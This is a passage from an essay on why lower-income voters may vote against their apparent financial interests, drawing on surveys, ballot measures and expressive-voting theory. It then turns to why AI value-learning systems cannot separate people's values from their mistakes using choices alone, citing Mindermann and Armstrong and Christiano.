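| Had placed themselves too low | 45.9% | 46.3% |

The effect was clearest among people who had overestimated their rank by more than one tenth. The share of them who wanted the government to give poor people money rose from 15 to 24 per cent, but the group had only 211 people, so the margins of error are wide. Among everyone who had placed themselves too high, support rose by 2.9 points, which could be chance, although the rise grows to 7.1 points and becomes statistically significant after adjusting for neighbourhood and personal characteristics. Support also rose by 3.7 points among people who had judged their rank correctly and so learned nothing new. This complicates the result a little, though it could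 also be chance, since figures for groups this small can vary a lot.

People who learn that they are richer than they thought don't always change their views on redistribution, but some Swedes did. *Richer (and Holier) Than Thou?* (Karadja, Möllerström and Seim, 2017) found that most Swedes underestimated how well off they were relative to others. When the researchers told some of them their true position, those who had underestimated it wanted less redistribution. But the change came from people who already leaned to the right, believed that taxes do economic damage, and thought that success comes from effort more than luck. Bublitz, who ran a similar experiment in several countries, found only a slight shift towards wanting less redistribution in Germany and Russia, again apparently among people who had underestimated their position.

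These effects are modest, but a self-interested voter doesn't have much reason to react strongly. In Meltzer and Richard's model, anyone who earns less than the average income gains from redistribution. A woman in the third tenth of the income distribution who thinks she is in the fifth would probably earn less than the average in either position. She may learn from her true rank that she would gain more than she thought, but she should already have wanted some redistribution. A brief remark from an interviewer is also a weak way to change someone's mind, and hearing the same thing for years from a newspaper or a union might have a larger effect.

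### When can a poorer voter expect to lose from redistribution?

A woman may know that she earns less than average and still oppose redistribution because she expects to earn more later. Roland Bénabou and Efe Ok showed in 2001 that this can be reasonable, because a majority of people can correctly expect to earn more than the average.

A hypothetical society has three equally large groups, whose members earn 20,000, 50,000 and 110,000 dollars this year and will earn 30,000, 66,000 and 84,000 next year. The average is 60,000 dollars in both years. The government is considering a 20 per cent income tax, with the revenue shared equally. A woman in the middle group would gain 2,000 dollars from it this year but lose 1,200 next year. If incomes then stay the same, she would lose money overall from a tax that lasts three years or more. The middle and top groups therefore vote against such a tax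 and outvote the poorest group, without anyone having made a mistake.

This works because higher earnings today bring less and less extra income tomorrow. The middle group earns 30,000 dollars more than the poorest this year, which becomes a lead of 36,000 next year. The top group is 60,000 ahead of the middle, but that shrinks to 18,000. In mathematical terms, expected future income $f(y)$ is an increasing, concave function of present income $y$. When that is so, someone who earns exactly the average now expects to earn more than the average later:

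$$f(\bar{y}) > \overline{f(y)}$$

Here $\bar{y}$ is today's average income and the right-hand side is the average of everyone's expected income tomorrow. In the example, a person on 60,000 dollars today would expect about 69,000. The same goes for people who earn slightly less than the average, so they can sensibly oppose a tax that would help them now. (In Bénabou and Ok's full model, good and bad luck keep creating new inequality, so incomes don't all converge.)

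The argument holds only if the tax lasts, since a voter who expects to rise next year would still gain from the tax this year. It also fails for people far below the average. The poorest group in the example gains from the tax every year, even though its income rises by half. So the hope of moving up can explain why a junior manager on slightly below-average pay votes for lower taxes, but not why someone who will need Medicaid for years does.

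Voters also can't be too worried about risk. Suppose the woman in the middle group, instead of being sure to earn 66,000 dollars, has an even chance of earning 30,000 or 102,000. The tax would then pay her 6,000 dollars in the bad year and cost her 8,400 in the good one. On average she still loses 1,200, but many people would pay that much for protection against a bad year. Bénabou and Ok found some support for their effect in American income records, but thought that the demand for this kind of insurance probably outweighs it.

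Americans also somewhat overestimate how often poor children become rich. In a 2018 study by Alberto Alesina, Stefanie Stantcheva and Edoardo Teso, American respondents put the chance that a child born into the poorest fifth of families would reach the richest fifth at almost 12 per cent, when it was closer to 8. Reading that mobility was low made left-leaning respondents want more redistribution. It also changed right-leaning respondents' beliefs about mobility, but again the policy preference that seemed to depend on those beliefs stayed the same.

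### The tax and spending law of 2025

The law Donald Trump signed on 4 July 2025 made most of the 2017 tax cuts permanent and reduced spending on Medicaid and food assistance. The Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the effects of laws for Congress, expects the poorest tenth of households to lose about 1,200 dollars a year on average, or 3.1 per cent of their income. It expects households in the middle to gain between 800 and 1,200 dollars, and the richest tenth to gain about 13,600.

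These figures compare the law with what would have happened if the 2017 tax cuts had expired. A middle-income worker who compares this year's tax bill with last year's will correctly find a much smaller gain. The averages also hide big differences among poor households. Someone who loses Medicaid may be thousands of dollars worse off, while someone who keeps it and never used food assistance may lose nothing.

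The timing makes it harder for people to learn from experience. The tax cuts came first, and many of the Medicaid cuts come after the midterms of November 2026. Under the 2001 law, too, most people got their tax cuts early, while the share going to the richest 1 per cent was due to grow from about 7 per cent in 2001 to 52 per cent in 2010. Voters who judged either law by what it had done for them so far would have missed much of what was coming.

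Some people on Medicaid, including the Trump voters in KFF's focus groups, also knew nothing of the plans to cut it. KFF's survey found worry about cuts, but someone can tell an interviewer that large cuts would worry her without knowing that Congress is about to vote on any. The Trump voters opposed the cuts once the subject came up, so here, unlike with inequality, the facts seem to lead people straight to an opinion on the policy. That opinion may still not be enough to make them vote for a Democrat.

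There is little sign in the 2026 results that the threat to Medicaid won over large numbers of poor voters. According to the ABC News figures, the Democratic lead in House votes grew by 18 points between 2024 and 2026 among people with family incomes under 30,000 dollars, the largest swing of any income group. But it grew by 16 points among people on 30,000 to 49,999 dollars and among those on 50,000 to 99,999, many of whom should gain from the law. The two-point gap could easily be sampling error. If the threat had won over many poor voters, the gap should have been larger, though more of them might have switched if they had known about it.

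### How many votes would the truth change?

A false belief explains a vote only if learning the truth would change the voter's opinion of the policy, and that change would be enough to change the vote. Suppose that, of 100 poorer people who vote against their apparent self-interest, 50 are wrong about an important fact. If 20 of those 50 would change their minds about the policy on learning the truth, and five of the 20 would then switch parties, false beliefs explain five of the 100 votes.

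Those numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the last step well. A voter who has heard the same false claim for twenty years may also need more than one correction. But except on the estate tax, correcting people's beliefs has changed their policy views so little that ignorance of these facts probably explains only a minority of the votes. It can explain a much larger share of people's opinions on a single obscure tax.

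Mistakes about income rank also don't seem to explain why richer people vote for higher taxes. Many rich people in Buenos Aires thought they were closer to the middle, but people there who had placed themselves too low supported help for the poor just as much after learning their true rank. In Sweden, the people who turned against redistribution after learning theirs were mainly those who already leaned right.

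## What does a single ballot reveal about the person who cast it?

Even a voter with all her facts right has to express everything she wants through a choice between two or three candidates. Each candidate offers a package of policies, and she can't vote for some policies in the package and against the rest. Her vote will almost certainly not decide who wins, so she may vote differently than she would if the decision were hers alone.

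To see what the packaging does, suppose we score two candidates on what they would do for a voter's finances and for her values. Candidate A scores +2 on money and −1 on values. Candidate B scores 0 on money and +1 on values. If $w_m$ is the weight she puts on money and $w_v$ is the weight she puts on values, A is worth $2w_m - w_v$ to her and B is worth $w_v$. She votes for B when

$$w_v > 2w_m - w_v, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad w_m < w_v.$$

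So a vote for B shows only that she puts less weight on money than on values. She might care about money nearly as much, or not at all.

We can draw even that conclusion only if we assume she sees the candidates as we do. If she believes A would do less for her finances, say +0.5, she votes for B when $w_v > 0.5w_m - w_v$, or $w_m < 4w_v$. She could care three times as much about money as about values and still vote for B. And if she believes A would do nothing for her finances, we can't infer from her vote how much she cares about money.

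More ballots tell us more about her weights only if the packages change. Suppose A offers +4 on money at the next election, everything else stays the same, and she knows it. She now sticks with B only if her weight on money is less than half her weight on values. If she switches to A, her weight on money is between half her weight on values and all of it. But if the parties offer the same packages every four years, ten ballots give us the same inequality ten times. Real elections also involve dozens of issues, each with its own unknown weight.

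Maelei Featheringham, a 20-year-old student in South Dakota, had several reasons for her votes in November 2026. Wetsch (2026) reports in *Citizenship voting, unclaimed property issues pass* that she complained about petrol prices and said that she and her fiancé, a well-paid electrician, couldn't get ahead. She also said that she had voted on "the person and what they believe", and that her votes reflected her disappointment with national leaders. She kept her votes private, but even if we knew them, we couldn't work out how much each reason had counted.

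### What happens when people vote on one policy at a time

Many American states also hold votes on single policies, often on the same ballot as the vote for governor or president. In all six such votes in the table, Republican-leaning states approved a measure to raise the minimum wage or expand Medicaid.

| State and year | Measure | Voted for it | Voted for the Republican |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arkansas 2018 | Minimum wage | 68% | 65% (governor) |
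| Idaho 2018 | Medicaid | 61% | 60% (governor) |
| Florida 2020 | Minimum wage | 61% | 51% (president) |
| Nebraska 2022 | Minimum wage | 59% | 60% (governor) |
| South Dakota 2022 | Medicaid | 56% | 62% (governor) |
| Missouri 2024 | Minimum wage and sick leave | 58% | 58% (president) |

In Arkansas, the vote shares for the higher minimum wage and the Republican governor add up to 133 per cent, so at least 33 per cent of voters must have backed both. That is about half of the governor's supporters. Some people skip the ballot measures, which lowers the minimum overlap a little, but even in Florida roughly one voter in ten must have chosen both Trump and a 15-dollar minimum wage. Someone guessing these voters' opinions on wages from their vote for president or governor would probably have been wrong.

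The totals show that a vote for a Republican is weak evidence that someone opposes higher wages or public health insurance. They don't show whether these voters were poor. A well-paid Republican could have supported a higher minimum wage because she thought it was fair, and a low-paid one could have opposed it.

In November 2026, South Dakota voted again on its Medicaid expansion, which covers people with incomes of up to 138 per cent of the federal poverty level (Dakota Free Press, *Amendment D*, 2022). The new measure would have ended the expansion if the federal government's share of the cost fell below 90 per cent (South Dakota Secretary of State, *2026 Ballot Question Pamphlet*, 2026). Voters rejected the measure by nearly 56 per cent to 44 in the unofficial count (KOTA, *Statewide Amendment Results*, 2026). On the same day, Republicans won every statewide office (Wetsch, *General election*,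 2026).

Julia Hellwege, a political scientist at the University of South Dakota, thought the early results on the state's four ballot measures split largely by party, with Republicans voting yes on everything and Democrats voting no. If so, many people were following their party, and a vote on a single policy would reveal little more than a vote for a candidate. But a perfect party split should have passed all four measures in such a Republican state, and two failed. More than 61 per cent of voters approved a measure restricting voting to citizens, and nearly 56 per cent rejected the Medicaid measure, so about 17 per cent or more must have voted yes on citizenship and no on Medicaid.

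Not every Republican-leaning state votes for higher wages. In June 2026, Oklahomans rejected a $15 minimum wage by 55.6 per cent to 44.4, according to KRMG's *Oklahomans vote "No" to State Question 832* (2026). Supporters blamed the timing, because the vote coincided with a primary election, when turnout is different. KTOK's *Oklahoma Voters Reject Minimum Wage Increase* (2026) reports that the minimum wage would have risen from $7.25 an hour to $12 in 2027 and $15 by 2029, and then increased every year with consumer prices.

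Even this measure combined two proposals. The Tulsa Regional Chamber, a business group, objected to the automatic increases, and a voter who agreed but wanted the 15 dollars had to accept or reject both. Opponents also warned that the law would raise prices and slow hiring, and a cashier who believed them might have voted no to protect her own job. Voting on one policy removes the candidates from the choice, but we still can't tell from the vote what the voter thought the policy would do.

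### The economic measures of November 2026

*Where voters stand on state ballot measures* (Treisman, 2026) reports that people voted on 146 statewide measures in the 2026 midterm cycle. Democrats swept the November elections, but many liberal measures failed and conservative ones passed, according to David Weigel, quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Broke with Democrats On Ballot Initiatives* (2026). This was often the reverse of what had happened in Arkansas and Florida, where people voted for Republican candidates and a policy that Democrats favour.

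The results on taxes were more mixed than Weigel's summary suggests. The day after the election, the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Colorado, Washington, and California Voters Raise, Protect Funding for Critical Public Services* reported that Californians had made higher income taxes on top earners permanent, Washington's voters had kept a new tax on millionaires, and Colorado's were on course to raise taxes on wealthy households and companies. The Center favours such taxes and had reason to stress these victories, but it also listed the defeats. Californians rejected a one-time 5 per cent tax on certain people with more than a billion dollars.

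Almost no Californian would have paid the billionaire tax, and most would not pay the top income taxes either. If people had voted only on their own tax bills and the services the money would buy, we would expect them to have passed both. Perhaps they worried that billionaires would leave the state, or thought it unfair to tax wealth that people had already paid tax on. The Center blames the opposition campaign, which rich donors funded heavily. We can't tell from the vote totals which explanation is right.

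Property taxes are a better test, because many ordinary people pay them. Wyoming voters rejected a tax exemption for homeowners that would have taken up to $125 million a year from local schools and emergency services. Florida voters approved a measure that could eventually abolish all property taxes except those for schools, at a cost of about $12 billion a year. A Wyoming homeowner who voted no seems to have turned down money, but keeping the tax could be in her material interest if she has children at the local school or lives far from the nearest fire station.

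### Randomly mixing the packages

Voters can only respond to the packages that politicians put together. Researchers can make up their own. For their book *The Bitter End* (2023), the political scientists John Sides, Chris Tausanovitch and Lynn Vavreck used a very large survey to measure what they call revealed importance. It works like this:

1. A respondent first says whether she supports or opposes each of 44 policies, such as a border wall or a higher minimum wage.
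2. She then sees two imaginary futures, which differ on two to four randomly chosen outcomes. In one, for example, the government might build the wall and raise the minimum wage, while in the other it does neither.
3. She picks the future that she would prefer, and does this ten times with different outcomes.

Because the computer mixes the outcomes at random, she will often have to give up one thing she wants to get another. If an issue matters a lot to her, she will usually pick the future in which she gets her way on it, whatever else that future contains. The researchers measure an issue's importance by how often this happens. If a share $s$ of people choose the future with their preferred outcome on an issue, its importance is

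$$s - (1 - s) = 2s - 1.$$

If people ignored the issue, $s$ would be 50 per cent and the issue's importance would be zero. Tausanovitch and Holliday (2025), in *Income, education, and policy priorities*, find that the border wall has an importance of about 28 points among people who want it, meaning 64 per cent of them chose the future with the wall. Moving to a more merit-based immigration system has an importance of only 11 points among its supporters.

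It is important to compare people who hold the same position, because opposing preferences can cancel out. On average, impeaching Trump had no effect on people's choice of future, because about as many people wanted it as opposed it, even though both sides cared a great deal.

The survey ran from July 2019 to April 2021, with 494,169 respondents and almost five million choices. Tausanovitch and Holliday used it to test Frank's idea that working-class voters have come to care too much about culture. They compared people with family incomes under $50,000 to those with more than $100,000 and found nearly the same priorities. Across the 44 policies, the correlation between the two groups was 0.90 among supporters and 0.93 among opponents. The correlations between people with no more than a high school education and graduates were 0.86 and 0.91. The results were similar among Republicans alone.

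People's positions did differ. Poorer respondents were much more likely to choose futures with a higher minimum wage, guaranteed jobs and government health insurance, but also ones that let public buildings display the Ten Commandments. No major party offers that combination, a point Weeden and Kurzban made about low-income churchgoers in Kansas. A poor voter who picks the Republicans may therefore have the same priorities as a rich one. The mismatch also helps explain why a higher minimum wage can pass in a state that keeps electing Republicans.

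Tausanovitch and Holliday also conclude that values do not seem to be luxury goods, contrary to what Enke, Polborn and Wu argue. That conclusion goes further than their evidence allows. In Enke and colleagues' points survey, the richest people gave each social issue only 13 per cent more weight than the poorest did. For an issue that scores 20 points, that is less than three points, and two groups' scores can differ that much on every social issue and still have a correlation of 0.9. Poorer supporters of redistributive policies also tended to care slightly more about them than richer supporters did, which hints at the pattern Enke and colleagues would expect. But Frank's argument needs a large difference between the classes, and these results do count against that.

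Like the points survey, these experiments can't show how much money a respondent would give up for a wall or an abortion law, because none of the futures mentioned her own income. The most important issues in the results were impeachment, abortion bans, guns and immigration, which were also the ones the parties fought over most loudly. Some respondents may have picked the future that sounded more like their party's, and they had little reason not to, since their choice had no consequences for them.

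### What does it cost to vote against your own finances?

A national election resembles a survey in that one person's response rarely changes the outcome. Suppose a voter will lose $3,000 if candidate B wins. Voting for B costs her that money only if her vote changes the result.

In an American presidential election, candidates win electoral votes state by state. To be pivotal, a vote has to break a tie in its state, and that state has to be one that the winner can't do without. Gelman, Silver and Edlin (2009), in *What is the probability your vote will make a difference?*, multiplied the probabilities of these two things, using forecasts from the week before the 2008 election. On average, a voter had a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding it. The expected cost of voting for B is then

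$$\frac{\$3{,}000}{60{,}000{,}000} = \$0.00005,$$

or one two-hundredth of a cent.

The chance that a single vote decides the election depends on where the voter lives. In New Mexico, Virginia, New Hampshire and Colorado, it was about 1 in 10 million, which raises the expected cost of voting against her apparent self-interest to three hundredths of a cent. For 2016, Gelman (*chance vote will decide election*, 2016) estimated the chance at about 1 in 2 million in Pennsylvania and Wisconsin, and practically zero in Oklahoma and Wyoming.

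Elections without an electoral college are simpler. In *A new argument for estimating the probability* (2024), the philosopher Toby Ord argues that unless such an election is a foregone conclusion, the chance of deciding it can't be much lower than one divided by the number of voters. The reasoning is roughly as follows. With $n$ voters, there are about $n/2$ possible counts in which the underdog wins. If the underdog wins with probability $q$, those counts have an average probability of $2q/n$ each. Forecasts normally have a single peak, near the expected result, and get less likely further away from it. A tie is closer to that peak than any count in which the underdog wins, so it must be at least as likely as their average:

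$$P(\text{tie}) \ge \frac{2q}{n}$$

Nearly a million people voted in the Kentucky election in which Angel Strong chose Bevin. If the underdog had a 30 per cent chance of winning, her vote had at least a 0.6 in a million chance of deciding the result. If losing Medicaid would have cost her 6,000 dollars, the expected cost of voting for Bevin was at least a third of a cent, though probably well under a dollar.

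### The same vote can be worth a lot to other people

The result of an election affects everyone, however, not only the voter. Aaron Edlin, Andrew Gelman and Noah Kaplan argued in 2007 that this makes voting worthwhile for people who care about others even a little. If one candidate's policies are worth $100 more to each of 300 million people, the country gains $30 billion when that candidate wins. A single vote with a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the election then has an expected social value of $500.

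The size of the electorate hardly matters here. If twice as many people vote, each vote is about half as likely to decide the result, but the result affects twice as many people.

By contrast, for the voter who stands to lose $3,000, voting has an expected cost of $0.00005 to her and an expected benefit of $500 to others. She should accept the cost if she values a dollar for a stranger at more than a ten-millionth of a dollar for herself. In DeScioli and colleagues' village game, the equivalent threshold was never below about 0.09. Almost anyone who isn't completely selfish would meet the threshold in a national election, so voting against one's own finances can be sensible and needn't involve much sacrifice.

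It also means her ballot shows almost nothing about how generous she is, because someone who cares about strangers as much as about herself votes the same way as someone who cares about them a thousandth as much.

The $500 figure holds only if she is right about which candidate is better. If she is only 55 per cent sure, and the other candidate would be better by the same amount if she is wrong, the expected benefit falls to $50, which is still a million times the expected cost to her.

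Steelman takes the opposite view in *The Paradox of Voting*, arguing that one vote almost certainly won't affect anyone's well-being, so people should vote if it gives them satisfaction but would do more good by spending the hour on volunteer work. Steelman is right about the odds, but a tiny chance of a very large benefit can still be worth having. The comparison with volunteering is more persuasive, because a vote for president in Wyoming has almost no chance of mattering, and an hour at a food bank would very likely do more good.

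### Voting as cheering

Geoffrey Brennan and Loren Lomasky agree with Steelman that people vote largely because they find it satisfying, and they built a theory of expressive voting on this idea in *Democracy and Decision* (1993). They compare voters to sports fans, who cheer for their team although one more voice won't change the score. A voter may likewise enjoy expressing her faith, party loyalty or anger, whoever wins.

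Suppose that she will lose $M$ dollars if B wins, that her vote is pivotal with probability $p$, and that the satisfaction of voting for B is worth $e$ dollars to her. She votes for B when

$$e > pM.$$

If she alone chose the winner, $p$ would be 1, and only a satisfaction worth more than $3,000 could make her choose B. When $p$ is 1 in 60 million, a satisfaction worth just over a two-hundredth of a cent could make her choose B.

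A small $p$ alone is not enough to make anyone vote against her finances. If she cares only about her own money and gets no satisfaction from the vote, $pM$ is still above zero, so she votes for A. The theory works only if people get something from the act of voting that doesn't depend on the result.

It also predicts that people will vote for their own financial interest less often as their votes become less likely to decide the outcome. Three laboratory experiments have tested versions of this prediction, and their results conflict.

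Jean-Robert Tyran (2004) had participants vote on whether everyone should donate money to charity. According to the theory of expressive voting, more people should vote yes when a single vote is less likely to decide the outcome, because they can then feel generous at almost no expected cost. Tyran found no such effect, but participants tended to vote yes when they expected others to.

Timothy Feddersen, Sean Gailmard and Alvaro Sandroni (2009) did find the effect. Their participants were more likely to choose the option that seemed morally better over the one that paid them more when their votes were less likely to decide the outcome. The researchers suggest that in large elections, people who vote may pay more attention to ethics, and people who get no moral satisfaction from voting may stay at home, which would make the votes cast more moral without anyone changing their mind.

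Emir Kamenica and Louisa Egan Brad (2014), who came closest to the question about poor voters, asked whether poorer people vote against redistribution because it lets them express their ideology with little risk of losing money. If so, participants' financial interests should have mattered less when their votes were less likely to decide the outcome. But that likelihood made no difference to how strongly their financial interests influenced their votes on redistribution.

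The experiments may disagree partly because they let people affirm different things. Giving to charity, being fair to other participants and staying true to an ideology may not be equally satisfying. Laboratory groups are also much smaller than electorates, so each vote is more likely to decide the outcome. In a group of eleven, if the other ten are equally likely to vote either way, one vote breaks a tie about a quarter of the time. With $10 at stake, voting against one's own interest then has an expected cost of about $2.50, 50,000 times the expected cost to the voter who stood to lose $3,000. Someone who would pay at most ten cents to affirm her beliefs would vote selfishly in that group and expressively in a presidential election.

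But the theory also has trouble with some real elections. Swedish parents of young children each had a negligible chance of deciding the outcome, yet many seem to have voted for cheaper childcare. If people voted mostly to express support for a side, their own bills should hardly have mattered. A defender of the theory could reply that these parents enjoyed voting as parents, but if voting for one's own financial interest can also be expressive, the theory no longer predicts much. Many people probably never think about how unlikely their vote is to change the result, and vote as if they were deciding the matter themselves.

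### Protest votes in 2026

Pollsters sometimes ask voters directly whether they meant their vote to express something. In the Associated Press's poll of about 80,000 voters in November 2026, 43 per cent said they had used their vote for Congress to express opposition to Trump, who was not on the ballot, and 16 per cent to express support, according to Abbott. Roughly four in ten said Trump had played no part in their decision, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

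The poll doesn't show that the 43 per cent were expressive voters in Brennan and Lomasky's sense. Although the question used the word "express", people could agree with it and still care who won. Someone can vote both to express opposition to a president and to elect a Congress that will block his plans, and the poll also found a strong desire for Congress to do more to check the presidency.

Some people may also have protested by not voting. In South Dakota, turnout fell from nearly 60 per cent of registered voters in 2022 to just under 50 per cent. The political scientist Jon Schaff told Wetsch that some Republicans might have stayed at home because they were angry with the president or the party. He wasn't sure, partly because he would have expected Democrats to do better if that had happened. But if some did stay at home for that reason, a program trained only on ballots would miss them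 and wrongly treat the Republicans who voted as representative of them.

### Do cheap choices show values more purely?

A single ballot may reveal a voter's moral beliefs because it has so little effect on her own circumstances. Suppose a woman believes that abortion is wrong but can't afford to lose her health insurance. If voting for the anti-abortion candidate would make her lose it, she might vote the other way, and an observer wouldn't learn about her belief. When her vote has almost no effect on whether she keeps her insurance, she can follow her conscience.

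But because a single vote is so unlikely to decide the election, people can also use it to support things they would give up very little for. Imagine two women who would each lose $3,000 if candidate B, who opposes abortion, beat candidate A. One would pay $4,000 to see abortion banned. The other would pay only $20, but she likes voting the same way as the rest of her church. If either could choose the winner alone, the first would pick B and the second would pick A, but in a national election both may well vote for B.

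A learning system that treated each ballot as a choice between outcomes would conclude that banning abortion was worth at least $3,000 to both women. If they vote as Brennan and Lomasky think, it can safely conclude only that voting for B was worth more than a two-hundredth of a cent to them. The first estimate is 60 million times the second. If Kamenica and Egan Brad's result carries over to real elections, people vote more as if they were deciding the outcome, and the error would be much smaller. The experiments are too few and too different for us to know which account is right.

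Brennan and Lomasky point out that voters can express spite as easily as kindness. A man who would never evict an immigrant family himself might enjoy voting for a candidate who promises to. His ballot shows that he finds the promise appealing, but not that he would want to watch it being carried out.

A vote that requires little sacrifice can be fair evidence of which side someone wants to be on, but it is poor evidence of what she would give up for it. People who rate chatbot answers for AI developers are in much the same position. For example, a rater can prefer the answer that recommends a salad but still buy a burger.

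## Can an algorithm separate values from mistakes using choices alone?

A learning system rarely has to rely on a single ballot, but even thousands of choices of the same kind don't help it work out which ones reflect people's values and which are mistakes. An invented example shows why.

Many voters in similar circumstances choose between candidates A and B. B's policies would cost each of them $1,000 a year, but 70 per cent vote for B. If we measure utility on a scale that makes $\beta$ equal to 1, then under the Boltzmann formula the utility of B minus the utility of A is the logarithm of the odds of choosing B:

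$$\ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} = 0.847$$

Suppose the programmer allows for only one motive, money. Most voters choose B, who leaves them $1,000 poorer, so the system can fit the data only by giving each $1,000 a value of −0.847, and it infers that these voters dislike money.

Nobody would accept that, so the programmer adds a term $v$ for everything else that voters prefer about B, such as his position on abortion. Let $k$ be the weight they put on $1,000, and let $c$ be what they believe B will cost them, in thousands of dollars. The data then require

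$$v - kc = 0.847$$

This is one equation with three unknowns, so many combinations fit. The table shows four of them and, for each, the share of voters who would choose B if everyone knew what he would cost.

| Explanation | $k$ | $v$ | Believed effect of B on income | Share for B at a known cost of $1,000 | Share for B at a known cost of $3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| They dislike money | −0.847 | 0 | −$1,000 | 70% | 93% |
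| They care about money and other things | 1 | 1.847 | −$1,000 | 70% | 24% |
| They care little about money | 0.1 | 0.947 | −$1,000 | 70% | 66% |
| They care only about money and are misinformed | 1 | 0 | +$847 | 27% | 5% |

An assistant would need to know which row is right. B's other policies are worth $1,847 to each voter in the second row, $9,470 in the third, and nothing in the fourth.

Counting more votes won't settle it. The 70 per cent has a margin of error of about nine points with 100 voters and almost none with a million, but with the larger sample we only learn more exactly that $v - kc$ is 0.847. Statisticians call this an identification problem, because no amount of such data could single out one explanation.

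Treating the voters as less reliable doesn't help either. If the programmer halves $\beta$, the utility gap needed to produce a 70 per cent share doubles to 1.694. For any positive $\beta$, the model implies that people who usually choose B prefer B. The programmer can conclude that they would be better off with A by their own standards only by using a model that allows for false beliefs or some other systematic error.

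(The example also leaves out two complications. If voters allow for how rarely one ballot matters, the $1,000 hardly counts and $k$ could be almost anything. And the 70 per cent may be people who would never leave B, in which case the share says nothing about how close the choice was for anyone.)

### Why the simplest explanation may be the wrong one

Even a system that watched these people all their lives, and so had far more evidence than a vote share, could not separate their values from their mistakes without assumptions about how people make decisions. Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) proved this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*.

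They start by giving the system more than any real one could have. It knows what a person would do in every possible situation, which they call her policy, $\pi$. It also knows how the world would respond. All it has to do is split her policy into a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which is their word for a decision model. A split fits her behaviour if the planner, given that reward function, produces her policy:

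$$p(R) = \pi$$

The first result is that any reward function can fit a person's choices. Suppose an algorithm starts from the hypothesis that a voter wants to be as poor as possible. It can pair that hypothesis with a planner that always outputs the policy she actually follows, whatever the reward function. The pair predicts everything she does, so her choices can't rule it out.

That planner is obviously a cheat, and the natural response is to prefer simpler explanations. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes a planner and a reward function together. Any pair that fits already contains the person's behaviour, because running the planner on the reward function reproduces it. So no pair can be much shorter than the shortest description of the behaviour itself. Unfortunately, three absurd pairs come very close to that minimum:

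- The voter wants nothing at all, and acts as she does regardless.
- She wants only to perform the exact actions that she performs, and she succeeds every time.
- She wants to avoid every action that she performs, and she fails every time.

Each of these adds a few lines of code to a description of her behaviour. A realistic account needs more, because it has to include how much she cares about abortion and about money, which policies she misunderstands, and by how much. Mindermann and Armstrong give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of someone's social security number, changes what that person will pay for something. The effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, and a full account of someone's biases would have to include the size of that difference.

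People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. Mindermann and Armstrong cite research in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour differently, and in which people's judgements of their own values changed with the order of the questions. Thomas Frank and the man with the Colonel Sanders bumper sticker would disagree about how much of the same Republican vote reflects the voter's values and how much is a mistake. A complete record of her behaviour can't resolve this, because they disagree only about how to interpret what she does.

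A standard way to favour simplicity is to halve an explanation's starting probability for every extra bit in its description. If the realistic account were 100 bits longer than an absurd one, it would start out about $10^{30}$ times less probable. Observing more choices could never change that ratio, because both accounts predict the same behaviour.

The system can also reverse the values it infers without making the explanation noticeably more complicated. I'd call this the most damaging problem if it were not so easy to fix. A realistic account might describe a voter who wants abortion banned and usually picks the candidate who would ban it. Putting a minus sign in front of both her reward function and her planner turns her into a voter who wants abortion to stay legal and usually picks the candidate she should oppose. Her ballots are the same, and the description is only two minus signs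 longer.

### What does the theorem assume?

The results about simplicity hold only for a "reasonable" computer language, meaning one in which operations such as adding a minus sign take little code. Someone could invent a language in which the right account of human values was the shortest program, but they would need to know the right account first. Mindermann and Armstrong also argue that realistic accounts are longer than absurd ones, though they call this a conjecture and don't prove it. Even if the conjecture were false, the reversed account would still be about as short as the right one, so simplicity alone could not tell a voter's values from their opposite.

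People have suggested other measures of simplicity, such as the program's running time, or requiring the planner and the reward function to be about equally complex. In an appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong show that using running time doesn't remove the problem. Requiring equal complexity would exclude the three absurd pairs, but it should still allow hybrids of them.

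Another idea is to look at how a person reaches a decision. The appendix describes Alice, who is playing poker with Bob and holds a strong hand. She may want to win his money or to flatter him by losing, and she calls in either case. If she wants money, she calls because her cards are good. If she wants to please him, she calls because his confident manner makes her think that he will win. If we could read her reasoning like a computer program, we could tell which she wants. But we would also have to know what each part of the program stood for, and nobody can yet read a voter's brain that way.

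The theorem holds even if the system knows what people would do in every situation, so watching them in more situations doesn't help. Suppose a woman votes for A on an ordinary day but for B after seeing a misleading advertisement. We would say the advertisement misled her, but her behaviour also fits a reward function that favours A before the advertisement and B after it. What she says about her vote is behaviour too, so it helps only if we assume something about when people are honest and know what they want.

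Yet people judge one another's motives all the time and often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong attribute this agreement to shared "normative assumptions", which are beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. Despite their theorem, they hope that a few modest assumptions of this kind would let a system learn the rest from data.

Modest assumptions rule out the absurd explanations. Assuming that people prefer more money to less rules out the first row of the table, and assuming that they get what they want more often than they would by chance rules out the reversed voter. But the other three rows describe ordinary people, and we need further assumptions to choose among them.

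*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that researchers can infer beliefs more easily when they can treat the reward as known, for example by assuming that a player who is serving wants to win the game. If we assume that our voters care only about money, with $k$ equal to 1, then their votes imply that they expect B to make them $847 richer. If we assume instead that they know the true cost, the same votes imply that $v$ is 1.847. We hoped to learn both the voters' values and their beliefs from the votes, but in each case we had to assume one to infer the other.

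### Why better predictions don't reveal values

The AI researcher Paul Christiano had reached a similar conclusion, less formally, in a 2015 essay. He imagined that we had unlimited computing power and a table of what a person would do after seeing anything at all, and that we had to find any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. He called this the easy version of the problem and thought researchers had made very little headway on it.

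Even a model that predicted a voter's choices perfectly would only let an AI system vote exactly as she does, mistakes included, so the usual way of improving a model, making its predictions more accurate, isn't enough to do better than she does. The system also needs a model of her errors, to identify which parts of her behaviour to discard. This is why Christiano calls the error model "the main affair". He also doubts that writing one would be any easier than writing a complete model of human behaviour.

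This argument matters less when the AI doesn't need to outdo the person. Christiano accepts that simple error models work well enough for narrow tasks such as driving, where people behave almost rationally. He doubts that they would work for designing a city or setting good policies. Voting is much closer to the second kind of task. Checking whether a voter got the government she wanted is harder than checking whether a driver reached her destination, because we would first need to know what the voter wanted.

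### Early attempts to learn values and mistakes together

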